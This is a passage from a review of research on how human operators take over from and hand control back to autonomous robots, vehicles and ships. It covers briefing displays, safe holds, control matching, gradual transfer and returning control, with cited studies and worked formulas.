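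These results don't really contradict those from Carnegie Mellon. People there watched one docking attempt at normal speed to see how it had failed, whereas the people monitoring aircraft had to find a few small changes among 50 moving symbols. Replay seems to suit working out how something went wrong, and a log seems to suit finding what has changed. An operator returning to a robot often needs to do both.

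The log also had an unrealistic advantage, because the software detected every change that counted in the experiment. A robot's log can be wrong, as the TaskBoard's checklist could, and an operator relying on it would then quickly reach a wrong answer.

Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to combine the two approaches for people supervising four simulated drones. A timeline marked each event with an icon. Selecting an icon showed the map as it had been at that moment, and one version could also play the events in between. People with either version noticed 90% of the events that had happened during their absence, compared with 75% for people without the timeline. The difference in recovery time was not significant, but an experiment with only nine students could easily have missed a real difference.

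One change in the experiment was hard to summarise in a log entry. A danger zone had appeared on a drone's route and was drifting south, so the better detour was to the north. An entry that recorded only the zone's appearance would have left out its drift. Even so, the timeline did not significantly improve decisions in complex cases like this one. Several participants found it cluttered, and most relied on the icons for targets and danger zones when deciding what to do. Scott and colleagues therefore recommended showing only events that affect the operator's goals.

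Software can now also search long recordings from a robot's cameras. In *What did the Robot do in my Absence?*, Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić (2024) gave 30 people 40-minute videos from robots that had explored underground sites without supervision. Participants answered questions about objects the robots had passed and events along the way. Everyone did one task with only the raw video, which they could speed up. For the other tasks, half the participants got ready-made summaries. The other half could type queries, and the software returned a storyboard of still images, a short video or a line of text.

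Queries improved accuracy. Converting the published model's coefficients into probabilities gives about a 49% chance of answering a question about objects correctly with queries, compared with 36% with raw video. For questions about events, the chances are about 64% and 51%. But the average task took about 630 seconds with queries and 474 seconds without them. Ready-made summaries made no significant difference to accuracy or time.

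Some of the extra time came from waiting for the software, which took 9 to 23 seconds to answer each query, depending on the format. Six queries, one for each question in a task, would have taken 54 to 138 seconds. Even with faster software, searching a recording would be too slow for a call for help that needs a response within 12 seconds. It makes sense when the robot is in a safe hold, or for reviewing an incident afterwards.

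The best format depended on the question. These are the estimated shares of correct answers with the ready-made summaries:

| Format | Questions about objects | Questions about events |
|---|---|---|
| Short video | 29% | 64% |
| Storyboard | 50% | 28% |
| Text | 14% | 33% |

Still images work well for finding an object but poorly for showing how something happened. When asked whether the robot had knocked down a door, 12 of the 15 people who saw the ready-made storyboard answered "no" or "not sure", even though it included a picture of the fallen door. Text did badly too, apparently in part because people had no picture to check it against. Summaries could also leave things out. When people asked about blue barrels, the software often showed the obvious one and missed another in the background.

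*Atlas* (2026) measured workload, which Katuwandeniya and colleagues did not, in a test of an interface for reviewing long records of work by AI agents. Thirteen of the 14 participants reported a lower workload than with the ordinary interface, and the median fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. One participant said she needed more time to learn to use the new interface properly, which could be a problem for an operator who only opens such a tool in an emergency. The study set the same time limit for both interfaces, and its participants had no robot to take over, so the result is encouraging mainly for unhurried review.

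### Why the robot called, and how sure it is

An operator can know everything the robot has done and still not know why it did it. The scientists who worked with the rover in the Atacama had this problem. A display of who holds control doesn't solve it, because it shows which functions the software is performing but not why the software chose what it did.

The simplest solution is a short message that gives the robot's goal, the obstacle and how certain the robot is: "Removing battery. Handle not found. Position uncertain by 2 centimetres." A useful message may be harder to write than its length suggests. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), some participants wrote requests for help with a robot's task and others acted on them. The writers spent a median of 21.2 minutes composing requests for six trials, or about three and a half minutes per trial.

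*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested indicators that give an operator reasons to step in. A wheeled robot followed a preset route through a mock disaster site while participants looked for victims. They could switch to teleoperation at any time. Throughout each five-minute run, they also had to judge whether pairs of 3-D shapes were identical or mirror images, so they repeatedly had to return their attention to the robot.

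In one run, the screen showed three scores between 0 and 1, for signs of human activity (such as scattered belongings), radiation, and noise in the laser scanner the robot used to navigate. The noise score measures uncertainty, since enough noise could stop the robot from finding its way. In the other run, participants had the map, video and raw radiation readings but no scores.

Among the 14 people in the analysis, the indicators significantly shortened the time taken to change the control mode after the situation changed (p = 0.040) and reduced workload (p = 0.007). People were also more confident in their own awareness. The indicators didn't significantly improve how many victims people found, how often they got the robot to its destination or how well they did with the shapes.

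These results are promising but tentative. Ruan and colleagues compared twelve measures without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and acknowledged that the study was exploratory. The strictest common adjustment would require p to be below about 0.004, and none of the results meets that. A rising score also triggered a warning sound, and participants had been advised in training to switch to teleoperation when the situation changed. The sound alone might have made them respond faster, without improving their understanding of the situation. Some participants waited for the three-second sound to finish before they switched.

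The indicators also described the robot's surroundings and the quality of its sensing, but not its goals or plans. Crossman, Marinier and Olsen (2012), in *A Hands-Off, Multi-Robot Display for Communicating Situation Awareness to Operators*, went further with a display called SAGE (Situations, Actions, Goals, and Environment). It showed uncertainty, ordered events by priority and changed the view automatically, using animation so that the changes weren't jarring. Two operators used it while controlling 14 robots in a 2010 competition, which their team won. This shows that such a display can work in a demanding setting, but not how much SAGE contributed to the win, because the team had other innovations too and the competition offered no comparison without SAGE.

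### Seeing the next movement in advance

A preview helps with projection, the part of awareness that suffered in the experiment with the simulated arm and the plutonium containers. It can show a robot's upcoming path or an arm's target position. The TaskBoard's wireframe arm previewed only the operator's own commands. After a period of autonomy, the operator also needs a preview of the commands the software has already sent to the arm.

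*Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) tested something close to this. Under impedance control, an arm moves toward a target as if a spring connected them. Ignoring damping, the force it applies is roughly

*F* = *k*(*x*ₜ − *x*),

where *k* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, *x*ₜ is the target position and *x* is the arm's actual position. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, an arm stuck 2 centimetres short of its target pushes with 10 newtons, and one stuck 6 centimetres short pushes with 30. The arm looks the same in both cases because the target is invisible.

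The experimenters drew the target in augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real scene. Seventeen people then used the arm to lift and slide objects. Seeing the target cut lifting time by 24% but made no difference to sliding. Participants' comments suggested that it helped them control the force, line up the gripper and avoid overshooting.

Showing the arm's target could help in a takeover. If the arm in the equipment bay is pushing against a jammed battery, its target may lie well inside the slot. The arm could then lunge forward when an operator who doesn't know this frees the battery. With the target on the screen, the operator could move the target back before freeing the battery.

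But the participants operated the arm continuously, so the target mostly reflected their own recent commands. The experiment didn't test whether people could understand a target that software had set while they were away. Completion time was also the only objective measure, so the result doesn't show whether people dropped fewer objects or used less force.

A better test of a preview would ask people what they expect the robot to do next. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) compared augmented reality with a mobile interface by interrupting the task and asking people about the robot's position, its motion and which part of the room it would enter next. The same questions would work just after a takeover, when a wrong prediction is most dangerous.

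### Choosing what to show first

The right order for checking the displays depends on how much time the operator has. If the arm is in a safe hold, the operator could first watch a 10-second replay of the last failed grasp, then check earlier steps in the log, and look at the arm's target before moving anything. An operator with only 12 seconds probably has time for just a short message and the current view, since the replay alone would use most of that time.

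| What the operator lacks | Display that supplies it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How the last action failed | 5 to 10 seconds of replay from one camera, with more views if a wrong diagnosis would be costly | Moderate: one experiment with people returning from another task, but they only named the fault |
| What changed during the absence | Event log linked to the current map | Moderate: large gains after interruptions, but in a simulated airspace with a perfect log |
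| Details from a long period of autonomy | Searchable recording, with still images for objects and video for events | Limited: better accuracy in one study of robot video, but slower and with no takeover |
| Where the robot is and where its camera points | Map, video and pose in one picture | Good for continuous driving, untested after an absence |
| Whether the robot is moving or stuck | Large, well-lit video | Weak: eight drivers, on robots with different cameras and lighting |
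| Why it needs help and how certain it is | Short message and indicators of hazards or poor sensing | Weak: faster responses and lower workload in one small study, but with a warning sound |
| What it will do next | Preview of its path or target | Weak for takeovers: one small study of continuous teleoperation, with a benefit in one of two tasks |

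## How should control pass between robot and operator?

A takeover can be unsafe even after a good briefing. The operator of the stopped arm could know exactly why it stopped and still drop the battery because the joystick was off centre when it became active. A handover procedure puts the steps in a fixed order to try to prevent such errors.

Some steps have stronger evidence than others. In the table, "judgement" marks safeguards that engineers use or recommend but that have not been tested in experiments comparing handovers with and without them.

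| Step | What can fail | Support for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the need | The robot misses its own failure | Competition cases and one small experiment |
| Enter a safe hold | Stopping is itself dangerous | Competition cases, and simulation for ships |
| Call the operator with a reason | The operator is busy, or can't tell what is wrong | Small user studies |
| Brief the operator | The operator settles on the wrong cause | Experiments, mostly without a takeover |
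| Settle which functions pass | A function keeps running unnoticed, or nobody performs it | Accident reports and judgement |
| Match the controls to the robot | The robot jumps when the controls go live | Accident reports and judgement |
| Transfer control | Person and robot both steer, or neither does | Judgement, and simulation for gradual transfer |
| Try a small command | The test itself does damage | Judgement alone |
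| Return control | The robot resumes with an outdated record | Demonstrations and judgement |

Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, knew of no published description of how a remote operator takes control of a driverless vehicle, so they asked nine teleoperation experts to describe the process. The experts gave similar sequences, in which the vehicle notifies the operator while it brings itself to a safe state, and the operator connects and assesses the scene before taking control. Their agreement suggests that this order is sensible but doesn't show that it prevents accidents.

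### Detecting trouble and stopping

Team WPI-CMU's robot at the DARPA Robotics Challenge is a good example of a machine that stopped early enough for a person to help. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *No Falls, No Resets*, describe how its software predicted falls. It estimated a "corrected capture point", roughly the place on the ground where the robot would need support in order to come to rest. In one direction, this is

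*x* = *c* + *v*√(*h*/*g*) + *d*,

where *c* is the position of the robot's centre of mass, *v* is its speed, *h* is its height, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *d* corrects for outside forces and errors in the robot's mass model. If *x* left a safe region inside the area spanned by the feet, the software stopped the current movement.

If the centre of mass is 1 metre up and moving at 0.1 metres per second, the speed term adds about 3 centimetres. If the robot weighs 150 kilograms and a wall pushes it in the same direction with a steady 100 newtons, *d* adds about 7 more. The software can therefore predict a fall when the centre of mass has barely moved. The team found that warnings based on the centre of mass alone usually came too late, while those based on the centre of pressure under the feet included too many false alarms.

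Atkeson and colleagues reported that simply stopping the robot gave its remote operator enough time to step in. At the rehearsal, the padding around the robot's head caught on a door frame as the robot stepped sideways through it. The software detected the sideways force, kept both feet on the ground and stopped. In the second run of the finals, a forearm failed just as the robot started to cut a wall, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. The software cancelled the arm movements and froze the robot's pose but left balance control running, since a robot on two legs would fall if everything switched off.

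The team credited the detector with preventing two falls at the finals, where their robot was the only one to attempt every task without falling or needing people to rescue it. They had no comparison without the detector, and they had also chosen a slow walk of four seconds per step, which let the robot pause at any point. A robot walking quickly may have no safe pose to stop in mid-stride.

On the first day, the detector missed a foot coming down across two cinder blocks. The operators noticed, stopped the robot and worked out a recovery, which it carried out without falling.

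A robot that yields a little on contact may need fewer takeovers. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) pushed a robot's socket onto a misaligned bolt 40 times. With a rigid controller, the force peaked at 163 newtons on average, and all 20 attempts ended in a safety stop that someone had to reset. With a controller that gave way under force, the average peak was 50 newtons, and none of the 20 attempts triggered a stop.

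### Should the operator also be able to start a takeover?

A robot can't request help with a failure it hasn't noticed. Sellner and colleagues tested this in their beam-assembly task. In one arrangement, the operator could step in only when the robots asked, and in the other, the operator could also step in unprompted. Working alone, the robots assembled a side of the square 75% of the time, and answering their requests did not improve on this for one of the two operators. The robots recognised too few of their own failures for requests to help much.

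Success generally rose as people became more involved, averaging 96% when the operator teleoperated the robot throughout. But full teleoperation took 1.5 to 2 times as long as any arrangement that included autonomy.

The comparison between the two arrangements is weak. Both operators were members of the project, because novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. Also, operators who waited for requests had another task to do and a blank screen, while those who could step in freely watched the robots throughout. Any advantage might therefore come from watching the robots rather than from permission to interrupt.

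People who can step in freely can do so at the wrong time. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could redirect the robot once per tunnel, and the experimenters then simulated the rest of the run. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, and the robot did not cover significantly more ground afterwards than it would have alone. More experienced people helped more, but in one tunnel the robot generally did better without help.

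Novices were about as confident in their interventions as the most experienced group, so an operator's confidence does not reliably indicate whether a takeover is wise. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, though experienced ones were more likely to step in unasked. The experienced group had only five people. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

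These results support allowing both kinds of takeover, with a stop button that always works. Operators who also want to control the movement could first see what the robot is about to try. The suggestion to add this step is a judgement, and the step would take time in an emergency.

The robot also has to decide when to stop trying and call. Sellner and colleagues' software compared expected times, using records of how the robots and each operator had done before. In a simplified version, the robot has a chance *p* of succeeding on its next attempt, which takes *s* seconds if it works and *f* seconds if it fails. The operator would need *H* seconds to catch up and finish the job. Another attempt saves time if

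*ps* + (1 − *p*)(*f* + *H*) < *H*.

If an attempt has a 60% chance of success and takes 60 seconds when it succeeds and 90 when it fails, the robot should try again only if the operator would need more than 120 seconds. The rule is based only on time, so a robot whose next failure might break something should call the operator sooner. Sellner and colleagues considered adding costs such as repairs but left that for future work.

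### When the robot can't just stop

Stopping may not make a ship safe, because it could be next to a fire. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, is drafting rules for autonomous ships that address the time between an alert and a takeover. A ship that leaves its planned operating conditions would have to enter a predefined fallback state, notify the operator and let the operator override it at any time. Its navigation software could not change the voyage plan without approval.

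In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built a fallback to fit this draft. Their software draws short, numbered routes over the open water in a camera image. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets pictures and text, then picks one route or tells the vessel to hold its position. They simulated the model's choices in ten harbour scenes with a fire and measured the average change in the vessel's distance from the fire.

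| Response | After 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | 0.3 m closer | 1.1 m further | 3.5 m further |
| Hold position | No change | No change | No change |
| Keep course | 4.0 m closer | 4.3 m closer | 4.3 m closer |
| Head to starboard (right) | 2.6 m closer | 2.9 m closer | 2.9 m closer |

The model's results after 60 seconds varied widely around the average, from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further. The times also exclude the median of 16 seconds the model needed to choose, because they start when the vessel begins to move. In five runs on a real vessel, a slower model took about 30 seconds to choose. A ship would need some other response during that delay, and holding position is a reasonable one because Christensen and colleagues found that stopping was acceptable or even best in many scenes.

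For a docking spacecraft, the fallback has to begin while there is still room to brake. If the craft closes at speed *v*, can brake at rate *a*, and the operator needs *t* seconds to take over, the call has to come at a distance of at least

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 2 metres per second, a craft travels 40 metres in the 20 seconds allowed for the operator to take over, and needs another 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 0.05 metres per second squared, for a total of 80 metres. If nobody has taken over with 40 metres left, the software has to brake by itself. A real craft would need an extra margin, and the software would have to know the craft's speed.

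Stopping a robot arm also doesn't stop whatever the arm is reaching for. *Human-Automation Allocations for Current Robotic Space Operations* (Chang and Marquez, 2018) describes how astronauts use the International Space Station's 17.6-metre arm to catch visiting cargo craft, which takes two to three minutes. The crew waits for mission control's permission to start. One astronaut then flies the arm while another watches the craft's movement and the time remaining.

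Some failures are too fast for any live takeover. *RoboPSer* (2026) tested two operators on a robot hand that spins a pen. They had up to 30 minutes of practice and could take over all or part of the hand, but neither recovered from any of the failures tested. Corrections optimised in advance did help. Signal delay can also prevent a quick takeover. A signal between Earth and Mars takes 4 to 24 minutes each way, according to *Unique Considerations for Human-Robotic Interaction in Human Spaceflight* (Marquez), so a rover has to stay safe for at least eight minutes before any reply to its call can arrive.

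### Calling and briefing the operator

Christensen and colleagues ran a small formative study during their five runs on the water, to improve the design rather than test it. Operators in a control room thought aloud while the vessel carried out the model's response to a diver's flag, then took over with a joystick. They needed the display to always show who was in control. They also wanted the hazard labelled in the camera view with its distance and bearing, because looking back and forth between the camera view and the map divided their attention. They preferred short phrases to dense text, and wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard.

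These requests are sensible, but the experimenters triggered every alert by hand. The study therefore can't show how operators would respond to false or late alerts, or whether the requested changes would improve takeovers.

The call also has to reach someone who can respond. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested software that spread the work of recovering from a nursing robot's failures between a remote and an on-site operator. The 20 participants worked in pairs, and whoever was assigned a failure had to pause another task to handle it. Sellner and colleagues' software didn't track how busy the operator was, so it could send one person requests for help with several tasks at once and leave the robots waiting. A simple safeguard is to have the operator acknowledge the call, and to pass it to someone else if they don't.

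The briefing can then use the replays and logs that helped people catch up in experiments. It should end with the operator naming the likely cause and what they intend to do first. If the operator can't do this and the robot is in a safe hold, it can stay there a little longer.

### Settling which functions pass

Even "stopped" can mean several things. The station arm has four modes without commanded motion:

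- In safe mode, it halts and rejects further commands until the operator turns this protection off.
- With the brakes on, mechanical brakes lock the joints.
- In standby, the motors hold the joints still.
- In limp mode, the joints give way when something pushes them.

An operator who expects standby but gets limp mode could let a load drift. One who doesn't realise the arm is in safe mode may think the hand controller has failed. The call to the operator should therefore include the arm's mode as well as the fault.

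Sellner and colleagues split most tasks into acting and monitoring, and let each pass separately between the software and the operator. When the camera robot lost sight of a marker, the operator could steer the camera while the software watched for the marker, which it recognised more reliably than the operator did. During docking, the software could move the beam while the operator judged from the video whether it had gone in. This uses each side's strengths but gives the operator more combinations to keep track of.

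Pagliara and colleagues chose a simpler rule for their bolting robot. Within a step, either the software or the operator has full control of the movement, so the operator has to stop the step to make even a small correction. Marquez noted that designers had no standards for combining control modes, or for assessing how this affects awareness and workload. The simpler rule is probably better for an operator who rarely takes over.

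### Matching the controls

A joystick that springs back to the centre starts with no command. An arm-shaped controller or a lever always has a position, which may differ from the robot's. In Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, the robot's hand position *x*ᵣ depends on the controller's position *x*ₒ:

*x*ᵣ = *α*(*x*ₒ − *c*ₒ) + *c*ᵣ,

where *c*ₒ and *c*ᵣ are the centres of the two workspaces and *α* sets the scale. If the controller is 3 centimetres from the matching position when it goes live, the robot will try to jump 6 centimetres at a scale of 2, or 1.5 centimetres at a scale of 0.5.

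Yan and colleagues avoid the jump by using motors to move the controller along with the robot while the software is in charge. The controller's position therefore already matches the robot's when the operator takes over with a single command, and the operator can feel where the robot's hand has gone. The team keeps *α* fixed because varying it continuously would break the match. The method needs a motorised controller, and the experiments measured how well the robot learned from corrections but did not measure how well handovers went.

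The humanoid controller in *CHILD (Controller for Humanoid Imitation and Live Demonstration)* (2025) takes the opposite approach. The operator holds both grippers closed for three seconds, and the robot slowly moves to match the controller. This works in open space, but an arm gripping a half-removed battery shouldn't move just to match the operator's hands.

*PAPRLE (Plug-And-Play Robotic Limb Environment)* (2025) describes software that records the starting positions of the operator and robot, then sends only changes from them, so neither has to move at the start. However, the operator can no longer tell where the robot's hand is from the position of their own. Yan and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to judge absolute position and scale.

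Pagliara and colleagues' interface helps the operator line up a hand-held stylus with the robot's tool before connecting the two. The controller also discards any commanded position too far from the robot's current one, which protects against a jump if the match is wrong. Levers need to match too, and the Nogales accident is good evidence that a mismatch is dangerous. However, engineers have not compared these four remedies in real takeovers.

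### Switching at once or gradually

Pagliara and colleagues' software brings the robot to a safe state and turns on the right controllers before control switches. This matters most when the operator starts the takeover, because the robot may still be moving. A clear switch also signals to both the operator and the robot which of them is in charge.

The alternative is to blend the commands for a few seconds. If *r* is the robot's steering command and *p* is the person's, the result could be

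*u* = (1 − *λ*)*r* + *λp*,

with *λ* rising from 0 to 1. A driver who turns the wheel too sharply on taking over would then have less effect at first. But blending can also combine two good decisions into a bad one. If the robot steers 20 degrees left around an obstacle and the person steers 20 degrees right, halfway through the transfer the vehicle goes straight at it.

*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the transfer of control to how well the driver is doing. In simulated lane changes, the car followed its path better and was more stable than with conventional transitions. The drivers were simulated too, so the result doesn't show whether real people would understand a car that only partly responded to their input.

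Two experiments with people examined how to divide control during a whole drive, rather than how quickly to transfer it after a fault. In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), people guided a simulated telepresence robot either by sharing control with it or by pressing a button to switch between manual and autonomous driving, and the outcomes were similar. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) likewise compares sharing the steering between driver and car with trading it back and forth.

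For a robot that can stop, the better default is to put it in a safe hold and then switch control all at once, because there is no movement to smooth out. Gradual transfer makes more sense for a vehicle that has to keep moving, because a sudden change in steering could cause a crash.

### Trying a small command

Before moving the station arm, the crew checks the cameras, the speed settings, the mode and the frame of reference, which determines what "left" on the hand controller means. When the arm moves, they confirm the motion on camera. The astronaut at the controls says each input and completed step aloud, and a second crew member verifies the step. Chang and Marquez based their account on observations, interviews and public documents, so it describes what experienced crews do but does not measure how many errors the checks prevent.

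The operator can also make a small test movement. In the equipment bay, the operator could command the arm to move 1 centimetre, away from anything it is touching. If the arm moves 2 centimetres, the scale is wrong. If it moves sideways, the operator has the wrong frame of reference or is looking through a turned camera. Such a test would probably have alerted the rescue competitor whose camera pointed to the side, because the picture would have slid sideways as the robot drove forward.

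The operator has to choose the test carefully, since any movement could release a jammed part. Even a successful test checks only what the operator looks at. One experienced operator used Pagliara and colleagues' teleoperated robot to tighten a bolt in 20 trials. The robot failed once, when its arm collided with itself. The operator didn't realise, although the screen showed the arm's whole posture.

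### Giving control back

The robot's record may be wrong when the operator has finished. For example, if the operator has removed the battery and put it on the floor of the bay, an arm that resumes at "remove battery" will reach into an empty slot.

Sellner and colleagues partly solved this by having the robots monitor results. While the operator used the crane to brace a connector, the camera robot watched the crane's position, and the team continued once the connector was secure. The operator could brace it in any way that worked. But if the operator did other tasks first, undid earlier work or changed the plan, the team lost coordination. The researchers left this problem open, and suggested that the software would need to recognise what people were doing and predict what they planned to do next.

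In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a language model makes a new plan from feedback after a person helps. The experiment didn't separate the effect of replanning from that of the physical help, so it can't show how much the replanning contributed. The paper also doesn't examine in detail cases where the robot misjudges whether an action succeeded, and a new plan based on a wrong judgement could be as bad as the old one.

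Until software can do this reliably, the robot should look at the workspace again, list what differs from its record and ask the operator to confirm the list. Pagliara and colleagues require the operator, after every step, to approve the result or send the robot back to its last known safe state. They acknowledge that approval depends on what the instruments can show. A joint can fail a later acceptance test even though its bolt reached the right torque and looked fine on camera.

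The software should also undo temporary settings. Sellner and colleagues' system returned every affected function to its previous mode when a task ended. This protects against leftover settings, such as the ankle controller that stayed on after Team MIT's robot had finished driving.

Deciding when to return control can also be difficult. Sellner and colleagues found that operators rarely gave up control voluntarily, so the software usually requested it back when an operator took much longer than expected. When operators did try to hand a task back, the software could return it to them immediately because it again calculated that they would do it better. Sellner and colleagues considered letting operators refuse the task altogether or require the robot to make the next attempt.

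Control may also pass from one operator to another. After astronauts catch a cargo craft, they hand the space station's robotic arm to the ground team, which attaches the craft to the station. The signal delay rules out hand controllers, so the ground team sends positions and joint angles, and needs exact numbers more than a feel for how the arm moves.

Wolf and Diermeyer's experts had the operator monitor the vehicle after it resumed driving itself, and then disconnect. For the arm in the equipment bay, the operator could watch until the arm finished the step after the one that failed. By then, an error in the arm's updated record would probably have shown up.
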